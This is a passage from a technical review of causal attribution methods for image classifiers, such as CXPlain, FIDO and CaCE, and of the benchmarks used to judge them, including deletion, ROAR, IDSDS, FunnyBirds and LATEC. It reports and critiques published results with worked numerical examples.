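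*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to inputs that influence one another, by splitting the total effect into direct and indirect parts. This matters less for pixels, since changing one pixel doesn't change its neighbours.

### Training a second network to explain the first

In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) train a separate network, the explainer, to predict how much hiding each region would raise the classifier's error. To make the training targets, the program hides one region at a time in every training image and computes

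Δε_i = ε(without region i) − ε(whole image), ω_i = Δε_i / Σ_j Δε_j,

where ε is the classifier's loss. The explainer learns to predict the shares ω_i from the image alone.

Suppose a classifier gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Hiding the face lowers the probability to 0.5, hiding an arm lowers it to 0.8, and hiding the wall has no effect. The loss rises by 0.588, 0.118 and 0, so their shares of the total increase are 0.83, 0.17 and 0.

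The causal claim rests on the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which x causes y if leaving out x makes y harder to predict. The definition assumes that no relevant variable is missing and that causes precede effects. Schwab and Karlen point out that both assumptions hold for a classifier, because its output depends only on its input. However, as with occlusion, removing parts of the image one at a time can miss parts that matter. If an image shows two goldfish and either one is enough for the classification, no single removal raises the error, and the shares become 0/0.

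The explainer was tested on 100 images from each of two tasks. Each test hid the regions that a method ranked highest and measured the fall in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the class probability. For example, a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 4.6. The other methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from reference images back through the network.

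| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 8 or 3 | Gorilla or zebra |
| Classifier's accuracy | 99.85% | 96.73% |
| Size of a region | 2 × 2 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Share of the image hidden | 10% | 30% |
| Best competitor | DeepSHAP | LIME |
| Result | CXPlain competitive with DeepSHAP | CXPlain better than LIME (p < 0.01) |
| Time to train the explainer | 499 s | 372 s |

Schwab and Karlen published the log-odds only as charts, so the size of CXPlain's lead on ImageNet is hard to judge. They ranked regions by absolute score, which may have contributed to the lead because it can penalise methods that produce negative scores, such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and CXPlain's scores are never negative. The test also closely resembles CXPlain's training, since both involve hiding regions and measuring how much the prediction worsens.

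Once trained, the explainer was about as fast as the gradient methods and much faster than LIME and SHAP, which used 10,000 altered copies of each image. But computing the shares directly takes only 197 classifier runs per image, one for each of the 196 regions and one for the whole image. This requires the true label, though the predicted class could replace it when the label is unknown. A comparison with the directly computed shares would have shown how much accuracy the explainer loses by predicting them.

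Ahmad and colleagues object that the explainer must be trained and doesn't show how the classifier works internally. Training takes time, but the more serious problem is that the explainer can be wrong, because it makes its map by predicting what an intervention would show, without running the classifier. If a classifier usually recognises gorillas by their faces but relies on a fence in one photograph, the explainer will probably still highlight the face. Randomising all the classifier's weights wouldn't change the map until someone retrained the explainer.

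The best explainer was a U-net, a network designed to outline objects. Schwab and Karlen chose it because they consider that task similar to explaining. In their gorilla example, the U-net highlighted mainly the animal, while LIME and SHAP also highlighted the wall behind it. This could mean that the classifier ignored the wall, or only that the U-net had learned to find gorillas.

Training several explainers on random resamples of the training images makes it possible to warn users about unreliable scores. The median of the explainers' predictions is the score, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile measures its uncertainty. On 100 MNIST images, wider ranges were associated with larger ranking errors among the most important pixels. Ranges from five explainers tracked these errors significantly better than random uncertainty values did, and ranges from 100 explainers did better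 still. However, the ranges cannot reveal a mistake that all the explainers share, such as missing two regions that can replace each other.

### Filling the gap with plausible content

CXPlain still hides regions with a simple fill. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a generative network to paint something plausible instead. The quantity they want is

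p(c | visible) = E[ p(c | visible, hidden) ],

where the average runs over plausible contents of the hidden part, given the visible part. Their method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the hidden pixels and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the probabilities to keep the class score high with as few visible pixels as possible. The final probabilities are the map, which takes about a minute per image.

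To isolate the effect of the fill, they ran the same search on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with several fills, including the mean colour, blur and random colours but not black. They also tested a masking network that Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal had trained to find important regions.

One of the two measures, the Saliency Metric, draws the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges the contents to full size and runs the classifier on them. The score is ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p), where a is the box's share of the image and p is the class probability. A box that covers a quarter of the image and gives a class probability of 0.8 scores −1.16. The other measure is the share of images for which the box fails to match a human-drawn one. Lower values are better on both measures.

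| Method | Saliency Metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, generated fill | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| FIDO, average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Trained masking network | 0.076 | 47.8% |
| Plain gradient | 0.577 | 52.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| Box over the central half of the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |

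The generated fill greatly improved FIDO's Saliency Metric but gave its worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that a small region can be enough for the classifier without matching the whole object. The Saliency Metric is also a fairly neutral test of the fill, because cropping requires no fill. But a single stray pixel can greatly enlarge the cropped box, so fewer stray pixels may explain part of the improvement. Grad-CAM may also have been at a disadvantage on this metric, because Chang and colleagues chose its threshold to minimise localisation error. It scored slightly worse than a fixed central box, which contains no information about the classifier.

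Both FIDO's search and its generated fill contributed to the gain. On 1,000 images, an earlier mask-search method scored 1.097 with blur and 0.535 at best with generated content, while FIDO scored 0.763 and −0.092 (lower is better). In another test, pixels were replaced with generated content in order of importance, and FIDO with the same generator needed the fewest replacements to lower the class score. Using the same generator for the method and the test favours FIDO, but versions with other context-based fills also beat those with simple fills.

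A realistic fill creates a different problem. Suppose FIDO keeps only a duck's beak and the generator paints the rest of the duck around it. The classifier may then recognise the painted body and ignore the beak, but the map will mark the beak as important. Similarly, in Janzing and colleagues' example, the function ignores one of two equal inputs. If only the ignored input is visible, a perfect generator will fill in the other, and the ignored input will look sufficient. Chang and colleagues expect FIDO to improve as generators do, but generators that produce more realistic images would also be better at restoring a missing object.

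### Changing a property instead of a region

An attribution map that highlights a dog's head doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the shape of the head, the ears or the colour of the fur, since all of these involve the same pixels. Changing the colour while leaving the shape alone can show whether the colour matters. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method that changes factors a generative model learned by itself, but people may not be able to name those factors. Other methods start from a property that a person chose.

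*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a property's causal concept effect as the average change in the classifier's output that adding the property to an image causes. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, the "bicycle" score will be higher on average for photographs with cars, even if the classifier ignores cars. In that case, editing out the cars would show that they have no effect on the score.

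Few photographs come with a copy that differs only in the property being studied, so the method uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them from it. One version of the method generates pairs of new images that differ only in that property. Another encodes a real image and reconstructs it with the property switched.

To check the estimates, they built two image sets in which they could make the change exactly. One contained red or green bars, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. The other contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. The table compares the estimates with the plain difference in average output and with TCAV, an older method based on directions in a network's activations.

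| Images and share with the property in each class | True effect | New pairs | Switched real images | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

The newly generated pairs gave accurate estimates, while switching real images found only about half of the strong effects. Neither method reported a strong effect where the data contained only a correlation. The comparison is unfair to TCAV because a TCAV score is the share of images for which the property raises the class score, however slightly, so a score of 1 doesn't mean the effect is large. Goyal and colleagues didn't compare their method with attribution maps.

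### Editing a property gradually

CaCE describes a classifier's average behaviour. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, explain predictions for individual images. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and slowly increase how strongly it follows the instruction. This produces a series of images, and they run the classifier on each one. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is

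E[|∇_X F|] = (1/n) Σ_x |∇_x F(I_x)|,

where I_x is the image at step x, F is the classifier's output and n is the number of steps. They estimate each gradient from the outputs at neighbouring steps.

Suppose the edit turns a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. An age classifier's score for "young" might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, because some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last images would give an effect of zero. The gradients are −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mean of their absolute values gives an effect score of 0.24. Halving the size of the steps would roughly halve the effect score, so effect scores are comparable only for the same series of edits.

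Penzel and Denzler also shuffle the outputs 10,000 times to test whether they follow a systematic order. This test doesn't measure how large the effect is. One background edit was statistically significant with a score of only 0.00006.

For their synthetic bias test, they trained three classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. One used the full set, another only dark cats and light dogs, and the third only light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened the fur of a light dog. Both biased classifiers changed their predictions, while the unbiased one continued to predict "dog". For this image, the changed predictions revealed the bias much more clearly than the scores, which were 0.0099 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones. The average scores over all the dark cats in the test set differed more, at 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for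 the biased ones.

### Comparing a property score with a pixel map

Deletion and insertion can't be applied to a property score, because they require a ranking of pixels and the score is a single number. The difference between the original and edited images wouldn't provide a suitable ranking, because it shows where the editor changed the picture, not which changes affected the classifier. Localisation scores don't apply either, since properties such as brightness or orientation have no outline.

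Penzel and Denzler therefore compared their score with six attribution methods on a different task, predicting whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the attribution methods, they used the mean squared difference between the maps before and after the edit. They gave every method the threshold that maximised its accuracy. The skin-lesion classifiers had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The edit added a colourful patch, which appeared only with harmless moles in the biased training data.

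| Classifier | Property score | Best attribution method | Worst attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, unbiased | 86.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 84.3% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 82.2% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| Skin lesions, four networks | 92.9% to 95.5% | 78.0% to 80.3% | 72.8% to 75.9% |

This is weak evidence against the attribution maps. Penzel and Denzler compute their score from the same outputs that determine whether the answer changes, so anyone who has those outputs could check directly. The maps show the change only indirectly, through a measure that their designers never intended. The result does support the narrower point that a change in a map is a poor guide to whether the prediction has changed. Penzel and Denzler present property scores as a complement to attribution maps, not a replacement. A user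 also has to think of a property before testing it, whereas a map can draw attention to something unexpected.

### Edits that change too much

The main weakness of these methods is that an editing model may change more than the intended property. For example, an edit meant to darken a dog's fur may also blur its ears. If the darker fur lowers the "dog" score by 0.1 and the blurred ears lower it by 0.3, the user would wrongly attribute the whole drop of 0.4 to colour.

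The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* shows one attempt to edit the background that mainly altered the animal and another that replaced it. Penzel and Denzler instead darkened or brightened the edges of the photographs with a simple filter. With the strongest filter, the unbiased classifier mistook some dogs for cats, possibly because the filter had also darkened the animals.

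They recommend inspecting the edited images, which should expose obvious failures. But classifiers can respond to changes that people don't notice, so an edit that looks right may still change more than the intended feature. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their autoencoder, which might add cars when it is meant to add bicycles. They suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless, randomly assigned label should have almost none. On coloured MNIST digits, the first effect was 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the second was 0.003. Failing either check would be a warning, but passing both doesn't prove that an edit changes only the intended feature. For blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, they didn't have the true effect, so they used a second image generator as the reference. Close agreement between the two generators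 is limited reassurance, because both could change make-up along with hair colour.

Bjøru and colleagues deliberately let some properties change together in their causal model. They estimate the probability that setting a property would produce a given prediction in images that currently have neither the property nor that prediction. Their image generator can still add unintended changes.

Avoiding the editing model is safer where possible. In the skin-lesion experiment, Penzel and Denzler pasted real patches into photographs of melanomas, so they knew exactly what had changed. Networks trained on biased data scored 0.0021 to 0.0053, while those trained on unbiased data scored at most 0.0006. They also photographed three toy animals on a turntable to test CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP matched the animals to the right names best when they stood side-on, and no generator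 could have caused this effect.

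## Whether the rankings survive a change of test

The developers of causal methods ran most of the comparisons in which those methods came out ahead. They chose the metric, fill value, competitors and settings, any of which can change the ranking. The usual metrics also rely on masked images, which are out of distribution, so a fall in the class score may not mean that the classifier has lost evidence. Deletion and insertion work by masking, so when a method searches over masks, they test it on much the same thing it optimised.

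### When the fill does the damage

If a fill value is so unusual that it ruins the prediction wherever it appears, every map gets the same score. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found nearly this result with a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They first filled the removed patches with a "black" value far below any intensity in the test scans. The deletion AUC was 0.347 for Grad-CAM, 0.346 for Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients, and 0.355 for random order. All three are close to 1/3, the confidence of a classifier that gives three classes equal probability, so the fill probably destroyed most predictions within a few steps.

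They then used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch and so needs no fill. Both methods now scored 0.336, clearly better than random order at 0.512, although the same maps had looked no better than chance with the black fill. But black was an extreme choice. Filling with each scan's own minimum intensity was enough to separate Grad-CAM (0.323) from random order (0.476). The classifier was also right only 57% of the time.

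Attention masking isn't available for convolutional networks, whose filters pass over every position in the image. Some researchers instead fill the removed areas with generated content. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) reports that a method called Beyond Intuition ranked first under masking but not when a generator filled the removed areas, possibly because masking leaves the object's outline visible. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to paint the classifier's second-ranked class into the removed area. That generator cannot draw some ImageNet classes, and the test stops once 50% of the image has been removed because beyond that the generator often just adds a new object.

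### Testing a method on what it optimised

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) designed a method, SHAPE, to get misleadingly good scores on deletion and insertion. SHAPE uses random masks like those of RISE, but scores a pixel by how far the class probability falls, on average, when the masks hide it. Most of the resulting maps make little sense to people. The table gives the average scores on ImageNet photographs.

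| Network | Insertion: SHAPE | Insertion: RISE | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: SHAPE | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.684 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.223 |
| ResNet101 | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.174 |
| VGG16 | 0.731 | 0.755 | 0.614 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats Grad-CAM everywhere and is about level with RISE. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs human judgement, but a map that people can't read may still be faithful to the classifier.

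SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than it looks. Let p be the chance that a mask shows a given pixel, F the average class score over all masks, and S the pixel's RISE score, which is the average over the masks that show it. The average over the masks that hide it must then be (F − pS)/(1 − p). SHAPE subtracts this from the score of the full image, f(I), which gives

f(I) − (F − pS)/(1 − p).

Only S differs between pixels, and a higher S gives a higher result. If both methods used the same masks, and enough of them, SHAPE would therefore rank the pixels exactly as RISE does. The unreadable blotches may come from sampling noise or from SHAPE's choice of masks, which hide about nine tenths of the image. The experiment is better evidence that methods built from random masks score well on masking tests than that bad explanations can.

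Methods that optimise a mask directly have a similar advantage. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents SEAMS, which searches for a soft mask that preserves the network's output. The paper reports that SEAMS had the highest insertion AUC on both transformers tested.

This does no harm if the goal is only to find a small set of pixels that keeps the predicted class, as it is for ReX. But a search over masks can find either evidence that the classifier uses in the real photograph or pixels that happen to work well against a black background. Deletion and insertion tests with the same fill cannot distinguish the two.

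### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem that masked images differ from those a network was trained on. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with pixels removed, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Several attribution methods did hardly better than a random ranking. Testing ten methods at five levels of removal would require training 50 networks.

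The more basic objection is that ROAR tests a new network instead of the one being explained. Suppose every photograph of a horse carries a watermark, and the classifier uses only the watermark. A perfect map would highlight the watermark. After ROAR removes it, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the map looks useless. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas attribution methods try to find the pixels a particular model uses.

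The holes can also give away the answer. If a map closely follows the outline of each object, removing the top pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a horse, and the new network can learn to read the hole. Information theory makes this precise. If C is the class and M is the mask, the mask leaks

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and the removal blanks the left side of every cat image and the right side of every dog image. Then H(M) = 1 and H(M | C) = 0, so the mask leaks one full bit. This is enough to name the class even if no part of the animal is left. A mask chosen at random leaks nothing.

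Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, evaluated ROAR and other tests on maps whose correct order was known. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into a reasonable map and checked whether each test ranked the noisier versions lower. Their own test, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes one network on randomly masked images and uses it for every method. It then removes only a random part of the top-ranked pixels, never more than were masked in fine-tuning. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the correct order when the tests removed top-ranked pixels and a ResNet classified the images. The signs are adjusted so that 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal.

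| Image set | Original map | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad, squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad, squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with pure noise near the top. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leaked information and possible problems in training. The shape of the maps may be another cause, because Grad-CAM highlights one compact area while noise scatters the top-ranked pixels over the whole image. Removing scattered pixels damages the entire object, which is also a likely reason why random order beat ReX on some deletion tests.

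When the tests instead kept only the top-ranked pixels, they all recovered the correct order on both image sets. This gives some support to Chockler and colleagues' preference for insertion over deletion. But a compact area is easier to recognise than scattered pixels, so a test that keeps pixels may give compact maps higher scores whatever they highlight. The experiment also compares each map only with noisier copies of itself, which is easier than ranking different methods.

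### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both the strange images and the leak by removing very little. Their test works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the classifier for 30 passes through ImageNet. In half of the training images, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros.
2. Remove each of the 16 patches of a test image in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
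3. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all the test images.

As a formula, the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, is

IDSDS = (1/N) Σ_n r( ⟨A_n,m⟩, ⟨f(x_n) − f(x_n without patch m)⟩ ), for m = 1, …, 16,

where A_n,m is the sum of the map's scores in patch m of image n, f is the logit of the correct class and r is Spearman's rank correlation. With only four patches, for example, a map might give sums of 5, 3, 1 and 2 while the logit falls by 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. The map has swapped the second and third most important patches, so r is 0.8.

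The training images match the test exactly. Each test compares an intact image with 16 altered versions, one per patch. The intact image is used in all 16 comparisons, so intact and altered images count equally, as they do in training. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or the class, so it reveals nothing about either, and the same network can be used for every method.

Fine-tuning changes the network. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on intact images and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images with the most damaging patch removed. The probability assigned to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the two versions, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The fine-tuned network is therefore similar to the original, but the score arguably applies only to the fine-tuned one.

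Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods, counting variants: 19 on an ordinary ResNet-50, two designed for transformers, and two networks with built-in explanations. They also scored the 19 with three other tests. Incremental deletion removes image patches cumulatively and uses an ordinary network. Single deletion is IDSDS without the fine-tuning. The third uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Higher is better in every column.

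| Method | Incremental deletion | Single deletion | IDSDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.528 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.559 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| Plain gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |

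Grad-CAM and its variants did best on the ordinary network. Once the training images matched the test images, a version of Integrated Gradients ranked first on both ImageNet and FunnyBirds. Fine-tuning lowered Grad-CAM's single-deletion score by nearly a third but hardly affected the score of Integrated Gradients with a random reference image. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM's maps partly show where a hole would disrupt the network's prediction, which matters less after the network has been trained on images with holes.

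The reversal is limited, since the winning margin on ImageNet is 0.019 and Integrated Gradients with the zero reference still ranks below Grad-CAM. Across all the methods, the rankings before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.89. Removing one patch instead of many changes the rankings more. RISE's score is three times that of Integrated Gradients on incremental deletion but two thirds of it on IDSDS.

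The ranking changes little when the test's settings change. Replacing the zero fill with random values gave a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original order, and replacing it with blur gave 0.96. Using four patches instead of 16 gave 0.93, and using 64 gave 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test could barely distinguish them.

Smoothing by averaging over noisy copies worsened the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.049, although Yeh and colleagues had found that it lowered infidelity slightly. A method can therefore look stable and faithful on one pair of metrics but score poorly on another metric of faithfulness.

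No method for explaining an ordinary ResNet-50 scored above 0.255, while BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet-33 computes evidence from small squares of the image, each 33 pixels wide, and averages it, so its map is a record of how it reached its answer. However, its accuracy is lower (68.4% after fine-tuning), and a test that removes one patch at a time suits a network that adds up separate patches. The B-cos ResNet-50, which also has built-in explanations but doesn't treat patches separately, scored 0.314 with an accuracy of 75.8%. Its score is probably a fairer indication of what networks with built-in explanations offer at full accuracy.

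IDSDS solves the problem of strange images but is still circular. Hesse and colleagues didn't include occlusion, which would get a perfect score if it used the same 16 patches and the same fill, because its map would consist of the same numbers that IDSDS treats as the right answer. CXPlain, which learns to predict the effect of removing single regions, would have a similar advantage. ReX might be at a disadvantage on images with several sufficient sets, where removing one patch may change little.

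These results are from 2024 and cover networks that were already standard then. F-Fidelity, from the same year, is the most closely related work, and a short search found no direct successor to IDSDS.

### Images with known answers

Experimenters can avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer by building it into the image. In FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, a program draws birds from separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, and can redraw a bird without its beak. This leaves no grey rectangle, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered image isn't unfamiliar to the network. RISE came second of the 19 methods on FunnyBirds, behind Integrated Gradients, although it had been well behind Grad-CAM on the photographs. The scores are close together, from 0.479 to 0.587, and results on cartoon birds with simple backgrounds may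 be a poor guide to results on photographs.

Casper and colleagues (2023) trained a network to give a chosen wrong label whenever a particular trigger, such as a small patch, appeared in the image. When the trigger changes the label, the cause is known, and a faithful map should highlight it. They ran 16 methods from a standard software library and measured the average absolute difference between each map and a mask of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

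A blank map is surprisingly hard to beat on this test. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 there and by 0 elsewhere, so its average error is 0.05. A map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.06 has a higher average error, 0.057, even though it ranks every pixel correctly. The test therefore penalises faint background scores heavily. Occlusion's success is still good evidence for intervening on the image, at least when the cause is one compact object.

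Another option is to build the network by hand. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) does this for a convolutional classifier, so the correct explanation is known from how the network was built. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses a trained network for its image tests instead. It treats the foreground shape plus a three-pixel border as the correct explanation and measures the share of the attribution that falls inside. A faithful map would score lower on this test if the network had learned to use the background.

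In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) combine four photographs in a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained. Positive scores on those two count as correct, and positive scores on the others count as false alarms. This labelling is only approximate, because a photograph of one animal can contain something that resembles another. Rao and colleagues' DiFull test avoids this problem.

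### How far the metrics agree

Most papers on causal methods report two or three metrics, and the choice of metrics matters only if they rank the methods differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, including deletion, insertion, IROF and the local Lipschitz estimate. It covers images, 3D scans and point clouds, with 7,560 combinations of method, metric, network and data, and 326,790 attribution maps.

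They ranked the methods by each metric and tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more than expected by chance. They did this for each of the nine pairings of three networks with three image sets: ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs. The table gives the number of pairings in which the agreement was statistically significant.

| Method | Faithfulness metrics | Stability metrics |
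|---|---|---|
| GradientShap | 9 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP | 7 | 9 |
| Plain gradient | 6 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 4 |
| LIME | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 3 |

The threshold was lenient enough that about one in nine would pass by chance. The ranks of occlusion and Score-CAM across the 11 faithfulness metrics therefore looked no more consistent than random ranks. Someone who wanted to make either method look good or bad could probably find a standard metric to do it. This matters for SUNY because it resembles Score-CAM and its reported lead rests mainly on deletion and insertion. Consistent ranks don't show that a method is good, since a method can also rank consistently low. Here, GradientShap was the best method overall, although it had done poorly against ReX on the size of sufficient sets.

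Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tested the metrics by adding three maps that explain nothing: random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the middle of the image. They compared these with nine real methods on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked the three dummy maps last. With a ResNet-50, deletion gave the random map a good rank, whether it removed pixels or patches. Another metric ranked the blob best on one image set and worst on the other.

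One advantage of removing patches was that the ranking of the methods hardly changed with the fill value (correlations above 0.85). With pixel-by-pixel deletion, the rankings from some pairs of fill values had correlations below 0.2.

They also found that the edge detector ranked among the most stable methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, the metric on which the causal-graph method had its clearest win.

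Rankings also change with the network and the data. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six kinds of network and four image sets, and the rankings often differed. They were very consistent between stages of training the same network. Earlier proposals for making evaluation more consistent did no better than the simple tests when the networks and data were more varied.

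Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. In their view, "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, so tests of different claims should be expected to disagree. Such disagreement therefore doesn't show that all these metrics are broken. This favours methods such as ReX, whose claim is exact, but a win on a test of sufficiency can confirm only that a set of pixels is sufficient, not that the map is better than one that makes a different claim.

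### Which causal methods outsiders have tested

The benchmarks above include several methods that work by masking, but not the main causal ones.

| Study | Masking methods included |
|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | RISE |
| Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, Score-CAM |
| Stassin and colleagues | RISE, Score-CAM |
| Fresz and colleagues | LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | RISE, SHAPE |
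| Poolpol and colleagues | None |

None of these six studies tested the causal-graph method, CexCNN, SUNY, ReX or CXPlain. A short search found no independent tests of ReX, SUNY or CXPlain. This may be partly because benchmarks tend to use the methods available in standard software libraries. Kelly and colleagues used ReX only to compare networks, and Kelly is one of its developers.

RISE provides the closest available evidence, since it shares the causal methods' masking but not their formal definition of cause. It ranked sixth of 19 methods on incremental deletion, seventh on IDSDS and second on FunnyBirds. Other researchers tested CexCNN in the SUNY comparison, but they were promoting a rival method.
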